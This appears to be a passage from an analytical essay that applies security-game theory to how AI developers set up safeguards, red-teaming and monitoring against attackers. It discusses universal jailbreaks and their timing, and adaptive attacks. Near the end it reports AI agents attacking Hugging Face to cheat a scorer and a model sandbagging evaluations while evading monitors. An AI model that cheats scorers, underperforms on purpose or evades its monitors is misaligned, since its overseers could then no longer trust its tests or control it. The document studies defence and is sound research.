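Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight error in observing the leader's move eliminates the leader's advantage. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, use the same payoffs as Conitzer's two-by-two game, so the monitoring example applies here too. In that game, committing to monitoring earned the defender a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Suppose the attacker sees a signal of whether monitoring is on, and the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

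1. Suppose the attacker is certain that the defender monitors. If the signal says that monitoring is off, the attacker puts this down to error and stays away.

2. The attacker therefore stays away whatever the signal.

3. The defender would then do better to drop monitoring and collect 3 instead of 2.

4. An attacker who works this out can't be certain that the defender monitors.

So there is no equilibrium in which the defender always monitors. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one from simultaneous play, in which the defender doesn't monitor, the attacker ignores the signal and attacks, and both get 1. This holds for any nonzero error, however small.

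The defender is still committed in this argument, because it can't change its action after the attacker has seen the signal. It loses its advantage because a different choice would not have changed what the attacker did.

### The equilibrium that survives

Van Damme and Hurkens pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the argument holds only for pure strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, which is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the error is small.

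Let e be the probability that the signal is wrong. In this equilibrium, the defender drops monitoring with probability e. A signal that monitoring is off is then equally likely to be right or wrong, since the defender drops monitoring and the signal is right with probability e(1 − e), the same as the probability that the defender keeps monitoring and the signal is wrong. The attacker is therefore indifferent between attacking and staying away after this signal, and attacks with probability 1/(2 − 4e), just often enough to cancel what the defender would save by dropping monitoring. After a signal that monitoring is on, the attacker stays away.

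The defender's payoff is 2 under perfect observation, 1.99 with an error rate of 1 per cent, and about 1.88 with an error rate of 10 per cent. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, solved an equivalent game by computer and found that this equilibrium exists when the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. At exactly three quarters, the defender gets 1.5. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in almost all games, with any number of players, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation can still be approximately reached when errors are small.

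But the no-monitoring equilibrium also remains, and it is unclear which one real players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome. Oechssler and Schlag studied how populations of players might learn the game. In nearly all the learning processes they considered, the players can end up without a first-mover advantage, and often this is the only long-run result. One reason is that each player would lose by departing from the no-monitoring equilibrium, while in the mixed one they are indifferent and have little incentive to return if they drift away.

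Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with students in Berlin, who played a similar game for money. Each leader chose either the Stackelberg action or the action from simultaneous play, and each follower received a signal of that choice.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders choosing the Stackelberg action in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
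| 0, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise discouraged leaders at first, but they gained confidence as they played. Followers mostly believed the signal. When it showed the Stackelberg action, only 16 of their 212 replies matched the one Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts. Leaders learned that followers would believe the signal, so committing was to their advantage.

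This is decent evidence that a little noise doesn't eliminate the advantage of moving first. However, the students knew the error rate and learned the leader's true choice after every round. Attackers probing a language model usually don't know the error rate or find out what the defender actually chose.

Observation costs, like noise, can remove the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it couldn't observe at all. A follower that is sure what it would see has no reason to pay, and the leader can then depart from its commitment unobserved. However, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that in contests where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, some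 equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment.

### A plan that is safe whether or not anyone is watching

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if a patrol can also cover any subset of its usual targets, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy. A defender that doesn't know whether attackers are watching can then use the same strategy in either case.

The proof first shows that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. This is a standard result for zero-sum games, and it carries over to security games because covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Rescaling how often the attacker picks each target can turn any equilibrium of the security game into an equilibrium of a zero-sum game with the same defender strategy.

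Suppose some best commitment left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could start from a coverage that achieves the minimum and reduce it on the targets the attacker favoured under the original commitment, until those targets were just barely the most attractive. The attacker would choose among the same targets as before, but they would still have more coverage than in the original commitment, so the defender would do better. The original commitment therefore wasn't the best. The subset condition matters because the defender has to reduce coverage of one target without changing coverage of the others.

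Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that a defender with several Nash strategies can pick any of them, since each is a best response to every equilibrium strategy of the attacker. They model uncertainty about whether the attacker sees the commitment by assigning a probability to it. Under the subset condition, the best commitment is part of an equilibrium whatever that probability.

The defender's payoff can still depend on whether attackers are watching. In the two-domain example, the defender's expected loss was 2.4 when attackers were watching and about 2.86 when they weren't. The result also assumes that an attacker who can't see the defence plays an equilibrium strategy rather than misjudging the defence.

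Without the subset condition, the two strategies can differ greatly. In this example, one patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if uncovered / covered | Defender's payoff if uncovered / covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 2 | 9 / 10 |
| 2 | 4 / 3 | −3 / −2 |
| 3 and 4, each | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

No sensible attacker would choose target 3 or 4, so patrols there help the defender only if attackers know about them. If attackers can't see the patrols, the defender always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker picks target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender commits first and attackers can see the commitment, it sends half its patrols to targets 3 and 4. This makes target 1 as attractive as target 2, and the defender gets 9.5 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor.

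Cases where the defender's best commitment is not a Nash strategy seem to be uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. When each patrol covered two or three targets and the attacker hit one, fewer than 6 per cent of games were such cases. They disappeared as the number of possible patrols grew.

### Protection that works only by deterring

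The two strategies differ much more often if the attacker can hit several targets at once. In random games with two or three simultaneous attacks, the best commitment often was not a Nash strategy, even when each guard covered a single target. To show why, the paper gives an example in which the defender has one guard and the attacker hits two of the three targets.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if uncovered / covered | Defender's payoff if uncovered / covered |
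|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 1 | −11 / −10 |
| 2 | 2 / 0 | −3 / 0 |
| 3 | 2 / 0 | −3 / 0 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster even if the guard is there, so guarding it is useful mainly because it may deter the attacker. A defender who commits first therefore covers target 1 two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. All three targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, and if the attacker chooses target 2 or 3, the defender's expected payoff is −5. Slightly more coverage on target 1 would break the tie in favor of targets 2 and 3.

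If the attacker can't see the coverage, the defender can't use the guard to influence the attacker's choice of targets. The attacker can hit target 1 only once, so its other attack must go to target 2 or 3, and whichever of these it attacks more often is hit at least half the time. Guarding that target saves at least 1.5 on average, compared with at most 1 for guarding target 1. The defender therefore leaves target 1 open, the attacker hits it every time, and the defender's expected payoff is −12.5.

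With such different payoffs, leading may be worthwhile even if attackers probably won't notice. Suppose attackers who don't see the leader's coverage behave as they would in the Nash equilibrium. The defender then gets −12.83, only a third of a point worse than with the Nash coverage. If attackers do see it, the defender gains 7.5 points, so leading is better on average when the chance of being seen is above about 4 per cent.

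A released model faces many attacks at once, so a developer probably shouldn't rely on the reassuring result for single attacks. Tracing who asked a dangerous question is like the guard at target 1. Tracing does little to limit the damage once someone has the answer, but it may deter people who know about it from asking.

### What outsiders can learn about a deployed model

Attackers learn the defender's policy most directly by sending prompts, but a few replies are weak evidence. In the example of the chemistry student and the poisoner, answering 20 per cent of the time deterred the attacker and answering 30 per cent didn't. Four refusals in a row have a probability of 41 per cent at the lower rate and 24 per cent at the higher one, so an attacker who sees them can hardly tell which policy is in place. More prompts would make the policy clear, but each one is also an attempted attack. Deterrence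 therefore depends on what people know before their first attempt, which they may learn from other attackers or from the developer.

Developers describe some of their safeguards in general safety policies and in system cards, the reports on testing and protections published with a new model. Attackers can check some of these claims. For example, anyone who knew the Fable 5 bypass could test Anthropic's claim that its new classifier blocked it. Outsiders can't run a similar test to find out how many people look for new weaknesses. Attackers may also learn little about the filter on a particular request from the frameworks that developers publish under California's SB 53, even if those frameworks are accurate.

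Monitoring is harder for attackers to see. An ordinary attacker who set off as many of OpenAI's moderation flags as the UK AI Security Institute's testers did might learn of the monitoring only when they lost their account. That would be too late to deter them, although other attackers might hear of it.

If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can measure the model's refusals as precisely as they like on their own computers, with no risk of a ban. But they can also remove those refusals, so seeing the commitment doesn't deter them. They can't learn anything from the weights about the filters and monitoring that the developer runs on its own servers.

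Attackers can see some parts of a hosted model's defence but not others. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies security games of this kind. The defender moves first on the parts attackers can see, and in effect chooses the rest at the same time as the attackers choose their move.

Majumdar and Chavan's race can show what this does to a budget. Suppose discovery costs 0.6 per unit and repair 1.2, as before, and the defender chooses both before the race. Their formulas give these results:

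| What the attacker sees | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Does it attack? | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rate | 1.91 | 1.24 | Yes | 2.32 |
| Repair only | 1.43 | 1.65 | Yes | 2.16 |
| Discovery only | 4.00 | 1.00 | No | 1.80 |
| Both rates | 2.83 | 1.41 | No | 1.59 |

With these numbers, making discovery visible saves the defender much more than making repair visible. This is awkward for developers, because outsiders can often see how quickly a developer fixes reported flaws, but it searches for unreported ones in private. Different prices could change the ranking.

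### Secrecy or publicity

Secrecy helps a defender because attackers have to search for a weakness. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 tactics to try and ten of them work. If it doesn't know which ones, it needs about 91 tries on average to find one. If failed tries carry no penalty, an automated attacker will get through them quickly and may post the result, so the secret protects the developer only briefly. If the developer closes an account after every ten failed tries, the same search uses up about nine accounts. Hiding a weakness is therefore most useful when failed tries are penalized, and it makes sense to tell attackers about the penalty. A developer can announce that it closes accounts and reports serious misuse without revealing what triggers either.

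When Anthropic first limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models, it announced the limits in general terms but hid them from the users they affected. Hiding such a limit denies attackers useful feedback, because they can't tell a deliberately weak answer from an honest failure. Harmless users can't tell either, and an outcry over the hidden limits led Anthropic to make them visible. So even where secrecy helps against attackers, customers may not accept it.

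Secrecy also makes a commitment harder to believe. A developer could drop a safeguard that nobody can see, and attackers may assume it has. If well-protected developers publish evidence of their defences, attackers may reasonably take another developer's silence as a sign of weakness.

Uncertainty about a safeguard can provoke an attack, as it seems to have done when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Telling the agents that the scorer didn't check how they had obtained their answers might have removed one motive, but they would also have learned that they could cheat freely. Announcing a real check might not have prevented the attack either, if the agents thought they could tamper with its records.

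An outside reviewer can reveal some of a defence without exposing its gaps. The reviewer would examine the filters, monitoring and test results in private and publish a judgment of how hard the system is to attack. The outside reviews in Anthropic's revised scaling policy partly do this, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers. A favourable judgment will also deter only attackers who believe it.

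## How well can a defender predict the attacker's best response?

A leader picks the commitment that does best against the reply it expects. If it expects the wrong reply, it may pick badly even when the commitment is binding and visible to attackers. Developers predict attackers' replies mainly by red-teaming. A test attacker looks for ways past a defence, and the developer uses the harm that attacker achieves to estimate the harm real attackers will do.

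### A test attacker that is too weak

Suppose a test attacker has the same goals as real attackers but knows only some of their attacks. Real attackers can do anything it can, so the test may understate their gains but won't overstate them. If the developer's losses rise with attackers' gains, the same is true of those losses.

The error can be larger for one defence than for another. Take two defences with made-up losses:

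| Defence | Loss to the attacks testers know | Loss to the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on known jailbreaks | 1 | 9 |
| Slower filter that checks every answer | 3 | 4 |

A developer that trusts the test picks the first filter, expects to lose 1, but loses 9. Comparing more defences could make this worse, because the defence that scores best may be the one whose weaknesses the testers happened to miss.

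A test can also badly underestimate the defender's loss and still lead to a nearly optimal choice. In Majumdar and Chavan's race to find a weakness, a defender with a discovery price of 0.6 deterred the attacker by raising its discovery rate to 4, at a total cost of 1.80. If the defender had chosen that rate after testing against a red team that searches half as fast as the real attacker, their formulas imply that the real attacker would find the weakness first 29 per cent of the time and the total cost would be 4.14. A defender that knew the true speed would have chosen a rate of 5.56, which would have lowered the total cost only slightly, to 4.07.

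Small errors matter more where the attacker switches abruptly between targets. In the example with two risk domains, the defender covered A with probability 0.6 because attackers gained 6 from A and 4 from B. If they really gain 7 from A, they attack A instead of B, and the defender's expected loss rises from 2.4 to 4.

Even if a red team finds no attacks, outsiders may still find many. If testers would find new attacks at an average rate of 0.03 an hour, a 100-hour search would find none about 5 per cent of the time. Outsiders searching for 1,000 hours at the same rate would find about 30.

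### How much the choice of tester matters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a defence by how long an expert needs to get past it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first in 10 minutes by finding and applying a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests.

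This is a roughly fortyfold increase, but it comes from two systems and concerns only biological misuse, which developers defend unusually well. AISI found that basic jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems, and it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A red team that stopped testing the second system after five hours might have recorded the same result as for a perfect defence.

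In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so a developer can't assume that its next model will be harder to attack just because it is more capable.

AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no second edition of the report. The later figures come from OpenAI's accounts of how AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI says that an expert took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that it worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours.

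We can't infer a trend from these numbers, because the subject, the model and the testers' access all changed. Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how difficult attacks are, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The GPT-5.6 tests are more useful as a comparison of two test attackers on one model. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Under this attack, the model completed 83.0 per cent of tasks with the safeguards' blocking switched off. With blocking on, it completed 10.0 per cent at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. AISI's experts kept finding other attacks that worked, but a developer that had only the CyberGym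 result might have thought its loss was close to zero.

However, AISI's testers probably had an advantage over most real attackers, because they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Before launch, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the testers reported, although AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The comparison therefore shows that OpenAI's automated attacker was too weak, but it doesn't show how much harm ordinary attackers could do. Kim and colleagues list this uncertainty about real attackers' abilities among the main limits on red-teaming.

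### Fixed and adaptive tests

Testing against a fixed list of attack prompts is an even worse way to predict what an adaptive attacker will do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

Fixed lists of prompts can also exaggerate how much newer models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a list of prompts that attackers wrote to jailbreak earlier models, which OpenAI says it therefore expected to score worse. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in a similar way, some of the improvement comes from how they were chosen. An attacker who can find the requests in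 the remaining 8.5 per cent and reuse them will also succeed much more often than the average suggests.

OpenAI took two precautions against this with Astra. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that was not used to generate training data. A separate test used attackers that read Astra's replies and adjusted over several turns. Astra passed that test only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Reporting results for different values of n is useful because a developer can then consider how many attempts its real attackers are likely to make.

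The other test results for Astra were mostly good. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In its own searches, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it added defences against them.

Testers may also disagree with the developer about what counts as a loss. In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8 per cent of the most severe biology prompts. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both figures could be right, because the prompts differ and a response can be safe without being a refusal. But a developer would predict a very different loss depending on which figure it used.

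### Learning from replies

A defender can also learn about attackers by committing to a strategy and watching how they respond. Suppose the defender in the two-domain example doesn't know what attackers gain from each domain. It covers A with probability 0.5 and sees an attack on A, so it tries 0.75 and sees an attack on B. The attacker must switch targets somewhere between those two probabilities. If the defender keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range, after seven trials in total it knows the switch happens between about 0.594 and 0.602.

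The defender loses about 23.8 over these seven rounds, but would have lost only 16.8 if it had committed to 0.6 from the start. The difference of 7.0 is its regret, the total payoff a leader gives up compared with a benchmark, here the best commitment against this attacker. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and theorists call the learning method "no-regret".

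In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009), Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala studied this problem for a single follower with unknown payoffs. The leader needs to see only the follower's reply to each trial commitment, but the same follower must reply every time and always give its true best response.

*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) deals with a sequence of different attackers. The defender knows the possible attacker types, but they can arrive in any order, including the order that is worst for the defender. The defender makes a finite list of commitments, most of them close to points where some type switches targets, and gives each a weight. After each round, it lowers the weights of commitments that would have done badly against that round's attacker, then chooses its next commitment at random in proportion to the weights.

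Regret here compares the defender's results with those of the best single commitment in hindsight. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the round, its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. If it sees only which target the attacker chose, the guarantee weakens to roughly T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these rates give 100 and about 464.

Neither method uses clues about who will come next. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) adds a context that both sides see before each round, such as the subject area in which a developer has deployed a model. Regret is then measured against a more demanding benchmark, the payoff the leader would have received by predicting every follower's type correctly. If an adversary can choose both the contexts and the types freely, regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the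 leader's average shortfall per round may not shrink.

Balcan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a fixed rule determines the follower's type from the context, and that the leader has a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. After each round, the leader learns the follower's type and crosses out the rules that gave a different type. It then chooses the commitment that minimises its regret in the current round plus the worst regret that could still follow. They prove that no deterministic method can guarantee a lower total regret.

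One example has n contexts and n attacker types, with each type appearing in exactly one context. The leader gets 1 if it matches the attacker's action and 0 otherwise, and each type always takes its own action. With three types left, the leader's best strategy is to pick each type's action with probability 1/3, which gives an expected regret of 2/3. With two left, the expected regret is 1/2, and with one left it is zero because the leader knows the type. The total expected regret is 7/6, whereas a leader that tried to name the type each time could be wrong twice.

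A leader may not need to predict the attacker's type. Balcan and colleagues construct a game in which learning to identify attackers is impossibly hard, but the best commitment is obvious because it is the same for all the types that are hard to tell apart. A developer can therefore ignore differences between attackers that wouldn't change its defence.

| What the leader faces | What it must see after each round | Guarantee |
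|---|---|---|
| One attacker with unknown payoffs | The attacker's reply | Finds a nearly optimal commitment after enough trials |
| Known types in any order | The attacker's type, or at least its target | Average regret shrinks to zero against the best fixed commitment |
| A type that depends on the context by one of several candidate rules | The attacker's type | The lowest total regret any deterministic method can guarantee |
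| Contexts and types that an adversary chooses freely | The attacker's type | None, as regret may grow with every round |

Developers rarely get this feedback. They learn about the attacks they detect, but the most damaging attacks may be the ones they miss. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitoring system for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 flagged 80.6 per cent of high-risk cyber cases. A developer that learned only from flagged cases would keep strengthening its defences against attackers it already catches. The last three guarantees also require the leader to know how every possible type of attacker would respond, so they don't cover attackers who invent something new.

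### Attackers who make mistakes

All the learning methods above assume that attackers best-respond. People often don't, and the quantal-response model describes them more realistically by assuming that an attacker chooses better options more often, but not always the best one. If option j is worth U(j) to the attacker, the probability of choosing it is proportional to e^(λU(j)). At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ rises its choices approach a best response.

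In the two-domain example, this changes what the defender should do. The table shows its expected loss.

| Coverage of A | Attacker best-responds | Quantal response with λ = 1 | Attacker picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.70 | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.93 | 2.00 |

When λ is 1, the best coverage of A is about 0.70. At 0.60, the attacker values both domains equally and attacks A half the time, which causes the defender large losses. Compared with 0.60, coverage of 0.70 lowers the defender's payoff by 0.40 if the attacker is perfectly rational and raises it by 0.35 if λ is 1.

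The defender's losses now affect its best coverage too, which they didn't against an attacker that always best-responds. If the defender lost 100 instead of 10 from an uncovered attack on A, its best coverage with λ = 1 would rise to about 0.94, because it has to guard against a damaging mistake by the attacker.

The defender can estimate λ from past attacks. At coverage of 0.70, B is worth 1 more to the attacker than A. If 73 per cent of attacks hit B, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, which is close to e to 1, so λ is about 1.

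Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested the quantal response model on volunteers in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011). Defence plans based on the model did better than those from the leading earlier method of allowing for human error.

Field evidence is less favourable to quantal response. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar, Ford and colleagues used records from a national park in Uganda to compare ways of predicting where poachers would strike. A method based on decision trees, which split cases by a series of simple questions, predicted attacks better than models similar to quantal response. During a month-long trial, rangers using its predictions found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares. So a defender is probably right to allow for an attacker's mistakes, but quantal response may not describe them well.

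People who attack language models may also make fewer mistakes that matter, because they can retry failed attacks. The quantal-response model is more useful for choices that attackers make once, such as which developer to target or whether to attack.

### Attackers who mislead the defender

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning from its attacks can choose targets that mislead the defender. In the two-domain example, an honest attacker faces coverage of 0.6 on A and gets 2.4 a round by attacking B. Suppose the attacker acts as if it gained 10 from A rather than 6. While the defender tests different levels of coverage, the attacker keeps attacking A until coverage there reaches about 0.714. The defender concludes that A needs more protection and moves coverage there from B. The attacker then switches to B, where it gets 2.86 a round.

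In the seven-trial search above, this takes four false replies, which reduce the attacker's total payoff by about 3.3. The attacker recovers that loss within eight rounds after the defender settles on its commitment. The defender's expected loss rises from 2.4 to 2.86, and the defender may never notice, because attacking B is the attacker's true best response to that commitment.

An attacker can mislead a defender that learns from its behavior by acting as if its gains equal the defender's losses, as in a zero-sum game. The defender then learns to play its maximin strategy, which it could have worked out without observing any attacker. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) found that such manipulation normally has this result in security games.

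They propose that the defender commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. Suppose 90 per cent of attackers gain 6 from A and the other 10 per cent really gain 10. A defender that believes every reply loses 2.86 to each kind. If it commits to coverage of 0.6 whatever it observes, it loses 2.4 to the first kind and 4 to the second, or 2.56 on average. Ignoring the evidence is better here, though in larger games the best policy would usually make some use of it. The defender must also be able to keep to its policy after seeing replies that seem to call for a change.

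An attacker gains from a false reply only if it cares about later rounds. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) uses this by having the leader, here the defender, deliberately delay its reaction to replies. Suppose an attacker values a payoff in the next round at 90 per cent of the same payoff now, and can never get more than 6 a round. A false reply that can affect the defence from the next round on could be worth up to 54 to the attacker. If the defender waits 60 rounds before using any reply, that falls to about 0.11. The attacker will then give a false reply only if it loses almost nothing in the current round by doing so, so the defender can use a learning method that tolerates small errors.

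A developer that waits 60 rounds to respond to a real attack leaves the weakness open in the meantime. It could instead fix that weakness at once and delay only broader decisions, such as how to divide its reviewers between subjects.

Most attackers on a public model probably have little reason to mislead the developer in this way, since the benefit would go mostly to other attackers. A state or a large criminal group that expects to keep attacking for years has more to gain.

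An AI model could also mislead the defender, since developers use models as test attackers. A model that deliberately searched badly for attacks would make a defence look stronger than it is. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could underperform in evaluations without being caught. In December 2025, AISI reported no evidence that models had tried to do this spontaneously.
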